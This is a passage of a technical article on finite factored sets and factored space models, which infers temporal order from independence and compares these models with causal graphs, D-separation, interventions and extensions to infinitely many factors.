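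Garrabrant replied in the discussion that he has in mind a distribution "in general position", meaning one that avoids such coincidences. This did not satisfy cousin_it, who objected that three yes-or-no variables with no constraints have no independences to reason from. The method starts to work if two of them are independent and the third is their XOR, which is already a special case, but it stops working if some of the probabilities are also 1/2. He wanted to know which real situations are special enough for the method to work but not so special that it fails. A line whose errors don't depend on the message seems a fair candidate, but data split at the median are not, because the split makes the probabilities 1/2.

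Near-coincidences also cause trouble, because analysts work with samples. With the original table, about 270 transmissions are enough for the expected difference in V between the two values of Y to be twice its standard error. If X is 1 with probability 0.49 instead of 0.4, the analyst needs about 28,000. With less data, Y may well appear to be independent of V, and accepting that result will make the analyst's database inconsistent.

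### Probabilities for mathematical statements

If the line flips a fair bit half the time, all four worlds have probability 1/4. Any two of X, Y and V are then independent, and together they determine the third. We could use any pair as factors, and each choice would put a different variable last. One commenter compared this to a matrix with a repeated eigenvalue, which fixes a plane of eigenvectors but no particular pair of directions within it.

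This case blocks one of the uses Garrabrant had hoped for. In 2016 he and four co-authors published logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to logical sentences. One of the first uses they considered was inferring logical causality, an order of dependence among logical facts. The attempt now seems to him "doomed to fail" with Pearl's method, because so many of the variables are deterministic functions of one another. Factored sets don't have that difficulty, but Garrabrant expects the uniform distribution on four elements to show up often in logical induction, at least approximately, and factored sets have no reasonable way to handle it.

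For example, suppose nobody has computed two particular digits of π. A reasoner with no better information would give probability 1/2 to each being odd and 1/4 to each combination of odd and even. "The first is odd", "the second is odd" and "exactly one is odd" then have the same independences as X, Y and V. We would like to say that the third statement depends on the other two, but the probabilities are symmetric among all three. Assuming general position doesn't help, because a reasoner who knows nothing about a digit has good reason to choose exactly 1/2.

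### Giving the graph a third node

Someone who prefers causal graphs can fairly object that we let factored sets use V but left it out of the graph. If we add V as a node, the graph method also finds the order. X and V are independent, each is dependent on Y, and they become dependent once we know Y. This is the pattern of a collider, so if there are no hidden common causes, both arrows point into Y.

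Garrabrant replies that the analyst had two columns of data, and Pearl's method gives no reason to add their XOR, V, rather than some other function of them. Adding every partition of the four worlds would introduce the deterministic variables that the graph method can't handle, whereas factored sets treat all the partitions alike from the start.

For the noisy line, we can check every pair of partitions. The four worlds have 14 partitions with more than one part, which make 91 pairs. With the probabilities in the table, X and V are the only independent pair. An analyst given only the four unlabelled worlds and their probabilities could therefore find X and V without knowing that one bit was sent and the other received.

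But the search doesn't single out Y. The other twelve partitions all have both X and V in their histories, so "were both bits 1?" also comes after X. Whether this is an advantage over the graph depends on how much we trust the two columns. If they record a bit sent and a bit received, adding their XOR by hand is easy. If the measurements were poorly chosen, the columns may not include the variables we need.

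Garrabrant illustrated the second case with a standard causal example in which smoking leads to tar in the lungs, which leads to cancer. Someone who recorded the same information as the total of everything harmful in the body and the ratio of tar to cancer would be looking for causal arrows between the wrong variables.

The researcher Koen Holtman responded to the charge that Pearl's framework has blinded people. He sympathised with research that tries to overcome this blindness but was mainly concerned with a different kind of blindness. His own work deals with the complex self-reference and indirect representation that can arise inside machine-learning agents that keep learning as they act.

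### Finding the primitive concepts

The result about X and Y can also be read as a result about concepts. The coloured symbol from the earlier example is "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1, and "bleen" otherwise. Both words come from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who asked in his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* what makes "green" a better concept than "grue" for drawing conclusions from experience. Suppose the symbol is 0 with probability 0.7 and, independently, blue with probability 0.8.

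The complexity of the definitions can't decide the matter, because the definitions are symmetrical. "Grue" has the more complicated definition for us, but for people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "blue" does, since a symbol is blue if it is a bleen 0 or a grue 1.

The probabilities can distinguish colour from grueness, because colour is independent of number and grueness is not. Colour and grueness are also dependent, since a blue symbol is grue with probability 0.3 and a green one with probability 0.7. People who speak of grue and bleen would find the same independence in the same four worlds, and would also infer that colour and number are both before grueness. Garrabrant thinks this gives formal content to the idea that colour and number are more primitive than grueness, and that being primitive is part of what makes a concept good for thinking about the world. He hopes that factored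 sets can answer the claim that nobody can really distinguish blue from grue, as Pearl answered the claim that correlation does not imply causation.

The answer depends on the data. If a printer chose the colour and grueness of each symbol independently, with suitable probabilities, number would be the derived concept. In the fair case, where the symbol is 0 with probability 1/2, colour is independent of both number and grueness, so the data give no reason to prefer number to grueness.

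### An older test for two binary variables

Researchers in causal inference had already asked whether X is independent of the XOR of X and Y. Lee and Spekkens begin with earlier work on additive noise models, in which the effect is the cause plus an independent error. For bits, "plus" means XOR, so the noisy line is such a model. The earlier work showed how to tell whether X causes Y, Y causes X or the two are unconnected, except in special cases such as uniform noise.

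The test compares products of cell probabilities. If Y is X plus noise, then p(0,0) · p(1,0) = p(1,1) · p(0,1), where p(x, y) is the probability that X = x and Y = y. In the table, both sides are 0.0216. If X were Y plus noise, then p(0,0) · p(0,1) would equal p(1,1) · p(1,0), but these products are 0.0324 and 0.0144. The first equation holds exactly when X and V are independent, so this is the same test as Garrabrant's. The earlier researchers assumed additive noise, while Garrabrant assumes only that the independence is structural and then proves the order for every finite factored set. Garrabrant and colleagues cite Lee and Spekkens for a method based on independence between functions of variables, and note that it covers only two binary variables.

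Lee and Spekkens go beyond additive noise. They write the probabilities of the visible cells as polynomials in the probabilities of the hidden bits, then eliminate the hidden ones with Gröbner bases, a standard tool for solving systems of polynomial equations. This gives each model a set of equations and inequalities that the table must satisfy. For the rival model with three hidden bits, for instance, the only constraint when no cell is empty is that p(0,0) · p(1,1) is greater than p(0,1) · p(1,0). They classified all models with up to four hidden bits, and found nothing new in a large number of models with five.

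They also prove that if one visible variable influences the other, a model with only common causes fits the same data. For the noisy line, let a hidden bit μ determine X, and let Y be the XOR of μ and the noise. This model has no arrow from X to Y, but every probability is the same, so we can't infer from the table that X acts on Y. In factored sets, the two descriptions are the same model, in which the history of Y contains the source of X and one other source.

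cousin_it made a similar point about the word "before" with an example about envelopes. Suppose several envelopes contain numbers. Alice may look into three of them while Bob looks into ten, including Alice's three. Or Alice may look into three and tell Bob, who then looks into seven more. Or Bob may look into ten and tell Alice what is in three. What Alice knows is strictly before what Bob knows in all three cases, even though in the last one she learns it from him. cousin_it concluded that the relation is less about causation than about depending on "fewer basic facts".

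He was replying to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had called history the most natural way to recover something like causal structure in these models. Christiano agreed that "causal" was not entirely the right word, but still saw a case for the definition. Garrabrant endorsed Christiano's view, at least provisionally, and said it pointed to the largest crux between his theory of time and Pearl's. An analyst who wants to know whether changing X would change Y therefore needs more than the result that X is before Y.

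### Can a computer draw these inferences?

Garrabrant proved both orders by hand. In 2021 he didn't know whether the general problem is decidable, that is, whether some program could always determine if a given order follows from a given database.

If an order does not follow from the database, a program can in principle discover this by going through all finite models until it finds one that satisfies the database and violates the order. If the order does follow, that search never ends. It would end if we had an upper limit, depending on the size of Ω, on the models we need to check. Larger models would still exist, but each would have the same order as some model below the limit. Garrabrant didn't have such a limit. A program could also search for proofs like the ones above, but he didn't know whether such a search could be efficient, and it would settle every case only if every order that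 follows has a proof of this kind.

The 2024 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues is about structural independence and doesn't return to these questions. Both papers rely on small constructed examples, and neither applies the method to a real dataset or presents a program that infers time. Practical use would also require a way to decide which independences in a finite sample to enter as rules, since a single wrong entry can make the database inconsistent.

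Garrabrant also suggests inferring the order directly from the probabilities, without a database. A distribution on n independent binary factors has n adjustable numbers, while a distribution on Ω has |Ω| − 1. If n is less than |Ω| − 1, the model can produce only a lower-dimensional set of the possible distributions, so finding the data in that set is evidence for the model. The noisy line has two adjustable numbers, 0.4 and 0.1, while a table with four cells has three. The distributions the noisy line can produce form the curved surface described by Lee and Spekkens's equation. This approach could work even when no two variables are independent, but the computation may be infeasible. Lee and Spekkens doubt that their procedure will scale beyond small cases, because the memory needed to compute a Gröbner basis can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

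## The mean of several measurements: factored space models and causal graphs

Three thermometers hang in a greenhouse. To keep the numbers small, suppose that each reads either 0 or 3 degrees, independently of the others. A computer sends the mean of the three measurements, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3, to a display. Half of the time the display shows the mean, and otherwise it shows one degree more. Let X stand for the measurements X₁, X₂ and X₃ together, Y for the mean and Z for the number on the display. Then:

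- X and Z are independent given Y. If the mean is 1, exactly one thermometer reads 3, and whichever one it is, the display is equally likely to show 1 or 2.
- Y and Z are independent given X. If the measurements are 3, 0 and 0, the mean is certainly 1, and the display can't tell us anything more about it.
- Z is not independent of X and Y together. If the display shows 4, all three thermometers must read 3.

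Garrabrant and colleagues use an example like this to argue that causal graphs can't capture deterministic relationships, in which some variables are functions of others. Such relationships are common in mathematics, physics and computer programs. They also arise whenever we describe one system at two levels of detail. The temperature of a gas, for instance, is a function of the kinetic energies of its particles, much as Y is a function of X.

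### The intersection axiom

Applied to the greenhouse, the intersection axiom states that if Z is independent of X given Y, and independent of Y given X, then Z is independent of X and Y together. Both conditions hold, but the conclusion is false. This can happen with probabilistic independence but not with d-separation, which satisfies the axiom in every graph.

To see why, take any graph with these variables as nodes. Since Z depends on the others, some path must connect it to them that is open when we know nothing, so this path contains no collider. Follow it from Z only until it reaches a measurement or the mean. If it reaches a measurement first, it doesn't pass through Y, so it stays open when we know Y, and the graph fails to separate X from Z given Y. If it reaches the mean first, it stays open when we know all the measurements, and the graph fails to separate Y from Z given X.

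We can therefore draw a graph that shows either independence, but not one that shows both. If we draw arrows from the measurements to the mean and from the mean to the display, Y separates X from Z, but X does not separate Y from Z because nothing can block the direct arrow between them. If we replace the arrow from the mean to the display with arrows from the measurements to the display, X separates Y from Z, but Y no longer separates X from Z. Both graphs satisfy the Markov condition and violate faithfulness.

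Independence can break the intersection axiom only if some combination of values has probability 0. Here the measurements 3, 0 and 0 never occur with a mean of 2. If the computer sometimes made arithmetic mistakes, every combination could occur. The display would then give us information about the computer's result even if we knew the measurements, and the graph that runs through the mean would imply every independence that holds.

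### Marking the nodes that are functions

Researchers working on causal graphs had noticed the problem by 1988, when Verma and Pearl's *Causal Networks* described an extension of d-separation for graphs with deterministic nodes. In this extension, a path is also inactive if the known variables determine some node on it. Geiger, Verma and Pearl published a rule of this kind in 1990 and called it D-separation, with a capital D. Mooij's *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) proves that D-separation is equivalent to ordinary d-separation after we add to the known variables everything they determine.

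D-separation, as Mooij defines it, covers the example of the mean, although Garrabrant and colleagues write that even D-separation doesn't. If we know the three measurements, they determine Y, so Y counts as known, and a known end node blocks a path. If we know only Y, it blocks every path from a measurement to Z. If we know nothing, the paths are open. D-separation gives the right answer in all three cases, so the example is an argument only against ordinary d-separation.

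The real weakness of D-separation is that it accounts for Y being some function of the measurements, but not for which function. According to *A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2024), D-separation captures structural independence in graphs with deterministic nodes but leaves the functions themselves "in general position".

Suppose a gardener copies the third measurement, X₃, into a notebook as W, and sometimes miscopies it. If we know X₁, X₂ and the mean Y, we can work out X₃, because the three measurements add up to three times the mean. W then gives us no further information about X₃, so the two are independent given X₁, X₂ and Y. D-separation misses this independence because it treats Y as a function of the three measurements but doesn't treat X₃ as a function of X₁, X₂ and Y. It therefore leaves the arrow from X₃ to W open.

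It has to, because the same graph would fit a computer that reported the highest measurement instead of the mean. If the first thermometer reads 3, the highest measurement is 3 whatever the third one reads, so W would still provide information about X₃. A rule that uses only the graph must give the same answer for the mean and the maximum. Mayer adds that D-separation doesn't apply to arbitrary variables defined on a graph, such as the difference between two measurements when that difference isn't a node.

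### Factored space models

Garrabrant and colleagues respond by including the functions in the model. Their factored space models restate the 2021 theory in the language of probability:

| | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying set | a bare set S with a factorization B | a product Ω of sets Ωᵢ |
| Factor | a partition in B | one of the sets Ωᵢ |
| Variable | a partition of S | a function on Ω |
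| History | a set of partitions | a set of indices i |
| Disjoint histories | orthogonality | structural independence |
| Inclusion of histories | time | structural time |
| Link to what we observe | f : S → Ω | O : Ω → Obs |

In 2021 Ω stood for the worlds that an analyst can tell apart, which are now called Obs, and in 2024 it stands for the underlying product. The background variable Uᵢ gives an element's value in the factor Ωᵢ.

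The aim has changed too. Garrabrant started from a bare set because he wanted to infer its factors, and with them an order in time. The 2024 paper starts from a product and uses it to represent a probability distribution. A pair (Ω, O) is a factored space model of a distribution P on Obs if we can assign independent probability distributions to the factors so that O has distribution P. In 2021 a model only had to satisfy a list of rules about orthogonality.

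A variable Y is derived from X on an event C if some function f gives Y(ω) = f(X(ω)) for every element ω of C. The mean is derived from the measurements on all of Ω. X₃ is not derived from X₁ in general, but it is on the event that the first and third thermometers agree. Derived variables have histories like any others, so we never have to decide which variables to represent as nodes.

The greenhouse needs four factors, one for each thermometer and one for the display's error, N. Each has two values, so Ω has 16 elements. The histories are:

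| What we know | History of X | History of Y | History of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | X₁, X₂, X₃ | X₁, X₂, X₃ | X₁, X₂, X₃, N |
| the mean is 1 | X₁, X₂, X₃ | none | N |
| the measurements are 3, 0 and 0 | none | none | N |

The histories of X and Z are disjoint once we know the mean, and those of Y and Z are disjoint once we know the measurements. They overlap when we know nothing. Other values of the mean and the measurements give the same results, so the model captures all three facts. It can also represent the notebook if we add a factor for copying errors. Given X₁, X₂ and the mean, X₃ can't vary, so its history is empty and it is structurally independent of W.

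Garrabrant and colleagues compare the three notions of independence by the rules they obey:

| Rule | Independence | d-separation | Structural independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry, decomposition, weak union, contraction | yes | yes | yes |
| Composition | no | yes | yes |
| Intersection | no | yes | no |

d-separation has a disadvantage because it obeys an extra rule that data with deterministic relationships can break. Structural independence differs from probabilistic independence only in whether composition holds, as in the encrypted message example.

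### One factor for each node and each setting of its parents

We can turn any causal graph over variables with finitely many values into a factored space. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. For every node and every combination of its parents' values, we introduce one factor, whose value is the value the node takes if its parents have that combination. An element of Ω therefore specifies a value for the node under every such combination, including those that don't occur. To find the nodes' actual values, we start with the nodes that have no parents and follow the arrows, at each node using the factor for the values its parents have.

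For example, take the graph X → Y for the noisy line, where the sender's bit X is 1 with probability 0.4 and the receiver's bit Y differs from it with probability 0.1. X has no parents and needs one factor. Y needs two, one for each value of X. Three binary factors give eight elements:

| X | Y if X is 0 | Y if X is 1 | Observed X, Y | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.054 |
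| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.486 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0.006 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0.054 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0.324 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0.036 |

Adding the rows with the same observed values gives 0.54, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.36, as in the original table for the line.

Garrabrant and colleagues show that a distribution factorises according to the graph exactly when this space is a model of it. They also state that each such distribution corresponds to exactly one assignment of probabilities to the factors, but the assignment isn't always unique. If X were never 1, we could give the factor "Y if X is 1" any probabilities without changing what we observe. Their other results don't depend on uniqueness.

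The chain rain → wet ground → slippery ground has five binary factors and 32 elements. The factors are r, whether it rains; w₁ and w₀, whether the ground is wet if it rains and if it doesn't; and s₁ and s₀, whether the ground is slippery if it is wet and if it isn't.

The history of rain is {r}, the history of wet ground is {r, w₀, w₁}, and the history of slippery ground is all five factors. Each history strictly contains the previous one, so rain is strictly before wet ground and wet ground is strictly before slippery ground. In general, a node A is strictly before a node B in the factored space exactly when A is an ancestor of B, meaning that a chain of arrows leads from A to B.

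Structural independence also agrees with d-separation. Suppose we know that the ground is wet. Then either it rained and w₁ is "wet", or it didn't rain and w₀ is "wet". This condition links r, w₀ and w₁, so rain now has all three in its history. Slipperiness depends only on s₁, so rain and slipperiness are structurally independent. If we know instead that the ground is dry, slipperiness depends only on s₀, and the two are again independent.

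No other pair becomes independent when we learn the remaining variable. If we know that it rained, wet ground has the history {w₁} and slippery ground has {w₁, s₀, s₁}, which overlap. If we know that the ground is slippery, this links all five factors, so the histories of rain and wet ground each contain all five.

The construction is useful for proofs but produces large models. A node with ten binary parents needs 1,024 factors of its own, one for each row of the conditional probability table that a causal graph would use.

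### Perfect maps in one direction

A graph, like a factored space model, can be a perfect map of a distribution. It is one if its d-separations exactly match the distribution's independences. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if some graph is a perfect map of a distribution, so is some factored space model for the same variables. The construction above provides the model, because its structural independences among nodes are the graph's d-separations.

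The converse is false. The proof uses a single factor with the values 0, 1 and 2. One variable is this value, and another is whether the value is greater than 0. The value determines the yes-or-no variable, which is therefore independent of itself given the value, but d-separation can't separate a node from itself by conditioning on a different node. The example doesn't apply if we consider only disjoint sets of variables, as many definitions of d-separation do.

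The greenhouse example is more convincing because X, Y and Z are distinct. For almost all probabilities of its four factors, the 16-element space is a perfect map for the measurements, the mean and the display, but no graph with those nodes is. Some distributions, such as the one for the noisy line with a fair bit and its XOR, have no perfect map of either kind, because d-separation also obeys composition.

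Converting a graph also doesn't reveal structure that the graph left out. In the eight-element model of the noisy line, the XOR has all three factors in its history, so it is not structurally independent of X, although the two are independent in the data. They are structurally independent in the smaller model, whose factors are X and the line's error. We can't get the smaller model from the arrow X → Y alone, because the arrow also fits a line that flips ones more often than zeros.

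### Noise terms under another name?

In a structural causal model, an equation gives each variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term. If the noise terms are independent, they look much like factors, so one could object that a factored space merely renames them. Garrabrant and colleagues draw the comparison themselves, noting that every variable in a structural causal model is a function of the independent background variables.

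The objection is correct about the factors. If we solve the equations of a finite, acyclic model with independent noise, so that every variable becomes a function of the noise terms, we get a factored space. The theory adds the conditional history and the theorem about it, which identify all the independences that follow from the independence of the noise. Mayer poses the problem this way, starting from a family of independent random elements. Someone who uses structural causal models could adopt histories without giving up the equations.

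Solving the equations loses information about what happens when we set a variable by hand. The noisy line, for example, has the same factored space whether X influences Y or the two only share a cause, so we can't use the factored space to work out how setting X to 1 would affect Y. Y would be 1 with probability 0.9 in the model where X influences it, and with probability 0.42 in the other.

A factored space built from a causal graph adds the assumption that "Y if X is 0" and "Y if X is 1" are independent. If a single error term instead determined whether Y copies X or flips it, they would always be opposites. We never observe both at once, so the observed distribution doesn't depend on which we assume, but answers to counterfactual questions can.

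### What replaces an intervention?

Pearl's theory represents an intervention by the operation do(X = x), which sets X to x regardless of its usual causes. Garrabrant and colleagues don't define such an operation, but we can define one in a space built from a graph. To make the ground wet by hand, we set both w₀ and w₁ to "wet" and leave the other factors unchanged. If it rains on half of all nights, the probability of rain stays at 1/2, whereas observing wet ground would raise it to 0.9.

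This works because we remember that w₀ and w₁ belong to the node for wet ground. The history of wet ground also contains r, so we could also guarantee wet ground by setting r to "rain" and w₁ to "wet", but that would change the weather. From histories alone, we would have no reason to prefer one method to the other.

Setting the mean of three measurements raises a similar difficulty. In the graph, we would cut the arrows into the mean, Y, and set Y to 2 while the thermometers read 0. A computer can report the wrong number, but the mean itself is arithmetic, so there is no mechanism to cut, and we can change the mean only by changing the measurements. Three sets of measurements have a mean of 2, and they have the same effect on the display but different effects on the gardener's note of the third measurement.

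Mooij argues that do(X = x) can be ambiguous in physical systems too. His example, adapted from Iwasaki and Simon, is a bath with a running tap and an open drain. Once the water level is steady, three equations hold: outflow equals inflow, outflow equals the drain's area times the square root of the pressure at the drain, and pressure equals gravity times depth. With an inflow of 2 and both the drain's area and gravity equal to 1, in suitable units, the outflow is 2 and the pressure and depth are both 4. There are at least three ways to set the depth to 1:

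| Method | Equation replaced | Outflow | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| cut the bath down to that height so that it overflows | outflow equals inflow | 1 | 1 |
| disable the drain and reroute the inflow to the outflow | drain equation | 2 | 1 |
| seal the bath at that height and keep it full | pressure equation | 2 | 4 |

Mooij therefore requires an intervention to specify which equation it replaces, which variable it sets, and the variable's new value. He represents the system by a bipartite graph with separate nodes for variables and equations. He also allows interventions that change the distribution of an external quantity, such as the inflow. The corresponding intervention in a factored space changes the probabilities of a factor.

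Replacing an equation has no such counterpart. Suppose we restrict the bath to finitely many values and take inflow, drain area and gravity as factors. Then outflow has the history {inflow}, pressure has {inflow, drain area}, and depth has all three factors, so outflow comes before pressure and pressure before depth. After we cut the bath down, depth is constant, pressure depends only on gravity, and outflow depends on gravity and drain area, so the order is reversed. We can describe both situations with the same factors, but we need the equations to get from one to the other.

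Garrabrant and colleagues complained that earlier extensions of causal models to deterministic constraints offered no criterion for independence. Mooij provides one, B-separation, for his bipartite graphs. It takes deterministic relationships into account, but like D-separation it uses only which variables appear in which equations, so it would also miss the independence in the notebook example. At present, bipartite graphs are better for predicting the effects of an action, and factored spaces are better for finding every independence among functions of the same variables.

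### One model or several?

The causal abstraction programme uses a separate causal model for each level of detail and relates the models by maps called transformations. For the greenhouse, a detailed model would have arrows from the three measurements to the display, and a coarse model would have one arrow from the mean to the display. The map would send each set of measurements to its mean.

We can test the map by comparing interventions. Setting the measurements to 3, 3 and 0 in the detailed model makes the display show 2 or 3 with equal probability, as does setting the mean to 2 in the coarse model. The other two sets of measurements with that mean give the same result, so the map preserves the effects of interventions on the display. It would fail for the notebook, whose entry depends on which thermometer reads 0. With separate models, we can therefore test whether "set the mean to 2"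 has a clear meaning for a given variable.

Garrabrant and colleagues suspect that the programme needs separate models only because no graph can be a perfect map once it contains both detailed and coarse variables. A factored space can contain both, so we can ask directly whether a measurement gives any further information about the display once we know the mean. With two separate models, no single graph contains all the variables in that question.

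The single space is more convenient, but it doesn't represent actions at either level. This matters for interpreting neural networks, where a researcher may want to change an internal state and see whether the output changes as a simpler description predicts. Garrabrant and colleagues mention this application as an interest but don't develop it, whereas other researchers have already applied causal abstraction to neural networks.

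## Infinitely many coin flips: extending the theory beyond finite sets

Every factored set so far has finitely many elements, and Garrabrant and colleagues define their factored spaces as finite too. To see what goes wrong without this limit, suppose we toss a coin forever. Each element of S is then an infinite sequence of heads and tails, and there is one factor for each toss.

The question "are infinitely many tosses heads?" has no smallest generating set. Finitely many tosses can't affect the answer, so any set that omits only finitely many tosses generates the question. A set that omits infinitely many tosses doesn't, because the omitted tosses could supply infinitely many heads by themselves. A smallest generating set would have to be contained in all the others. But for each toss there is a generating set that omits it, so the intersection of all generating sets is empty, and the empty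 set doesn't generate a question with two possible answers.

We could still call the intersection the history. The question would then have an empty history and be orthogonal to itself, which in the finite theory happens only to questions with one possible answer. Garrabrant thinks this may be "a feature, rather than a bug", because it fits Kolmogorov's zero–one law. Under this law, if the tosses are independent, any event that no finite group of tosses can affect has probability 0 or 1. With a fair coin, infinitely many heads has probability 1. If toss n lands heads with probability 1/2ⁿ, the expected number of heads is 1, and infinitely many heads has probability 0. An event A with probability 0 or 1 is independent of itself, since P(A) = P(A)², so the question is independent of itself in every product distribution (one in which the factors are independent), as its empty history would imply.

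### All heads and all tails

Garrabrant's other example is a problem for the fundamental theorem, which equates orthogonality with independence in every product distribution. The example compares the questions "are all tosses heads?" and "are all tosses tails?" A single toss can change either answer from yes to no, so every generating set for either question contains every toss. The two questions should therefore not be orthogonal.

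With ten fair tosses, the questions "Are all the tosses heads?" and "Are all the tosses tails?" are also dependent. Each has the answer yes with probability 1/1,024, so if they were independent, both answers would be yes about once in a million trials, but they can never both be yes. With infinitely many tosses, the probability of all heads is the product of each toss's probability of heads. This product can be positive only if those probabilities approach 1, while the probability of all tails can be positive only if they approach 0. At least one of the two events therefore has probability 0, which makes it independent of every other event. The questions are independent in every product distribution but not orthogonal, so Garrabrant does not expect the theorem to hold for arbitrary factored sets.

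### Three candidate definitions

He considers three ways to define orthogonality when there are infinitely many factors:

- Disjoint generators: X and Y are orthogonal if some set that generates X has no factor in common with some set that generates Y. Time is then defined from orthogonality.
- Intersection: the history of X is the intersection of all its generating sets, and the definitions of orthogonality and time stay the same.
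- Flattening: we merge the factors into finitely many groups and treat each group as one factor. X and Y are orthogonal given Z if they are orthogonal given Z for at least one such grouping.

The definitions give these results for the coin tosses:

| Pair of questions | Disjoint generators | Intersection | Flattening | Independent in every product distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Infinitely many heads?" and the first toss | orthogonal | orthogonal | orthogonal | yes |
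| "Infinitely many heads?" and itself | not orthogonal | orthogonal | not orthogonal | yes |
| "All heads?" and "all tails?" | not orthogonal | not orthogonal | not orthogonal | yes |

Garrabrant is most optimistic about flattening, although it doesn't match probability in two of the three rows. He conjectures that flattening satisfies the five rules of conditional orthogonality and that the other two definitions can't.

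The others break a rule in some cases. For disjoint generators, suppose a wheel picks a whole number n and we look at toss n. Let X be whether infinitely many tosses land heads. X is orthogonal to the wheel. Given n, it is also orthogonal to the toss we look at, because the remaining tosses generate X. By the contraction rule, X should then be orthogonal to the wheel and the observed result together. But the wheel could pick any toss, so only the full set of factors generates this pair, which leaves no factors for X, and the rule fails. Flattening avoids the contradiction because it requires one grouping that works for every n. Some group contains infinitely many tosses, and if the wheel picks a toss from that group, X and the observed toss share a factor. X is then not orthogonal to the observed toss given n, so the rule doesn't apply.

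Weak union fails under the intersection definition. Suppose we add one extra coin and a report of only whether X has the same answer as "is the extra coin heads?" X has an empty history, so it is orthogonal to the coin and the report together. Weak union would then make X orthogonal to the coin given the report. But given the report, X and the coin determine each other, and the coin is in the conditional histories of both.

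### Allowing fewer questions

Alex Appel (2021), in the forum post *Countably Factored Spaces*, keeps the intersection definition and excludes the questions that cause trouble. Appel assumes that S is a compact metrizable space, meaning we can define distances on S such that every infinite sequence of points has a subsequence converging to a point of S. The coin tosses satisfy this if we count two runs of tosses as close when they agree on a long initial stretch.

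Appel allows a partition only if the space of its parts is Hausdorff, meaning that any two parts have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. For a yes-or-no question, this means that the answer can't change in the limit. As n grows, the run with n heads followed by tails for ever approaches the run with only heads. The answers to "all heads?" and "infinitely many heads?" are no for every run in this sequence but yes for the limit. The condition therefore rules out both questions, and with them both of Garrabrant's counterexamples.

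It also rules out much else, since the only yes-or-no questions it allows are those that some fixed, finite set of tosses always settles. For example, it allows "When does the first head appear?", with "never" as a possible answer, but not "Does a head ever appear?"

Under these restrictions there are at most countably many factors, so we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Appel proves that histories exist, that the five rules hold, and that orthogonality implies independence in every product distribution, provided we condition only on closed sets. A closed set contains the limits of all its convergent sequences. Appel couldn't prove the converse. Garrabrant's proof uses polynomials, which here would become sums of uncountably many terms with countably many variables each. Appel thought the converse was fairly plausible and invited others to try to prove it.

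### Finitely many factors of any size

Garrabrant conjectured that the fundamental theorem holds for finitely many factors, even if each has infinitely many values, like the position of a pointer on a dial. Histories are still well defined in this case, because there are only finitely many sets of factors to intersect.

According to Appel, Daniel Filan independently extended all the results of the 2021 paper, including the fundamental theorem, to countable sets. A countable set can have only finitely many factors, because infinitely many factors, even with only two values each, would give uncountably many combinations. Mayer's post *The fundamental theorem for measurable factor spaces* presents a version of the theorem for pairs of events and any finite number of measurable factors, each of which has a specified collection of subsets that can be assigned probabilities.

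If we test independence for one value z of Z at a time, we can derive completeness, the harder half of the theorem, from the finite case. Whenever a set of factors fails to generate X or Y given z, some pair of elements shows this. There are finitely many sets of factors, so finitely many pairs are enough, and they all fit on a finite grid inside S. X and Y have the same histories on the grid as in the whole space. If those histories overlap, the finite theorem gives a product distribution on the grid that makes X and Y dependent given z.

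However, testing one value at a time is of little use for a continuous variable. If Z is the exact position of a pointer, each value normally has probability 0, so both sides of the theorem's independence equation are 0. Appel's result has the same limitation. Ordinary probability theory instead uses a narrow range around z and lets it shrink.

Mayer shows that this changes the answer even with two factors. Each factor can be thought of as a coin and a dial that shows a number from 0 to 1. Mayer constructs a variable Z whose relevant values each leave four possible elements, one for each combination of coin results. These elements form a rectangle, in which either of two values of one factor can occur with either of two values of the other. In the finite theory, the two factors would then be orthogonal given Z.

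Suppose both factors are uniformly distributed. A narrow range of values of Z corresponds to four small patches around the corners of the rectangle. In the case Mayer illustrates, three patches have the same area and the fourth is 1/16 smaller. Given Z, each coin shows its first side with probability 32/63, or about 0.508. The probability that both show their first sides is about 0.254, whereas it would be about 0.258 if the coins were independent given Z.

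If we instead give each of the four corners probability 1/4, we get another product distribution, under which the factors are independent given Z. To match conditional independence in both cases, the history of the first factor given Z would have to contain both factors under the uniform distribution but only the first under the four-point one. No single history matches every product distribution, so Garrabrant's definition of history doesn't extend to ordinary conditional independence, even with finitely many factors.

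### Ignoring events of probability zero

Mayer therefore starts from a reference distribution that makes the factors independent, and ignores every event with probability 0 under it. There can be any number of factors, even uncountably many, each of any size, and X, Y and Z can be any measurable functions of them. The theorem is that X and Y have disjoint histories given Z, apart from events of probability 0, exactly when they are independent given Z in every product distribution that gives probability 0 to the same events as the reference distribution.

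To make this possible, Mayer changes the definition of history. The factors inside a generating set must now be independent of those outside it given Z, replacing the requirement of a rectangle. Checking this independence under the reference distribution is enough. The five rules and strong completeness still hold.

This also removes both of Garrabrant's counterexamples. If the reference distribution makes all tosses fair, then "all heads?", "all tails?" and "infinitely many heads?" each have one answer that holds with probability 1, so their histories are empty. The histories can change under a different reference distribution. If toss n lands tails with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, the probability of all heads is about 0.58, and the history of "all heads?" contains every toss, while the history of "all tails?" is still empty.

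The drawback is that the theorem covers fewer distributions than it may seem to. If the reference coin is fair, the theorem doesn't cover a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 on every toss. With probability 1, the long-run share of heads is 0.5 for the fair coin and 0.6 for the other, so the two distributions assign probability 0 to different events. In the finite theory, all distributions that give every element a positive probability assign probability 0 to the same events. Mayer conjectures that a history defined on events instead of single outcomes would satisfy the theorem for all product distributions.

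The theorem also lets Mayer extend the inference about the noisy line from bits to real numbers. If X is structurally independent of X + Y, then the history of Y contains the history of X, by the same argument as for the XOR. But if X and Y are dependent and jointly normal, a common assumption in statistics, then Y is also independent of X plus some multiple of Y. Normal distributions therefore cause the same difficulty for real numbers as fair coins do for bits.

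### Continuous time

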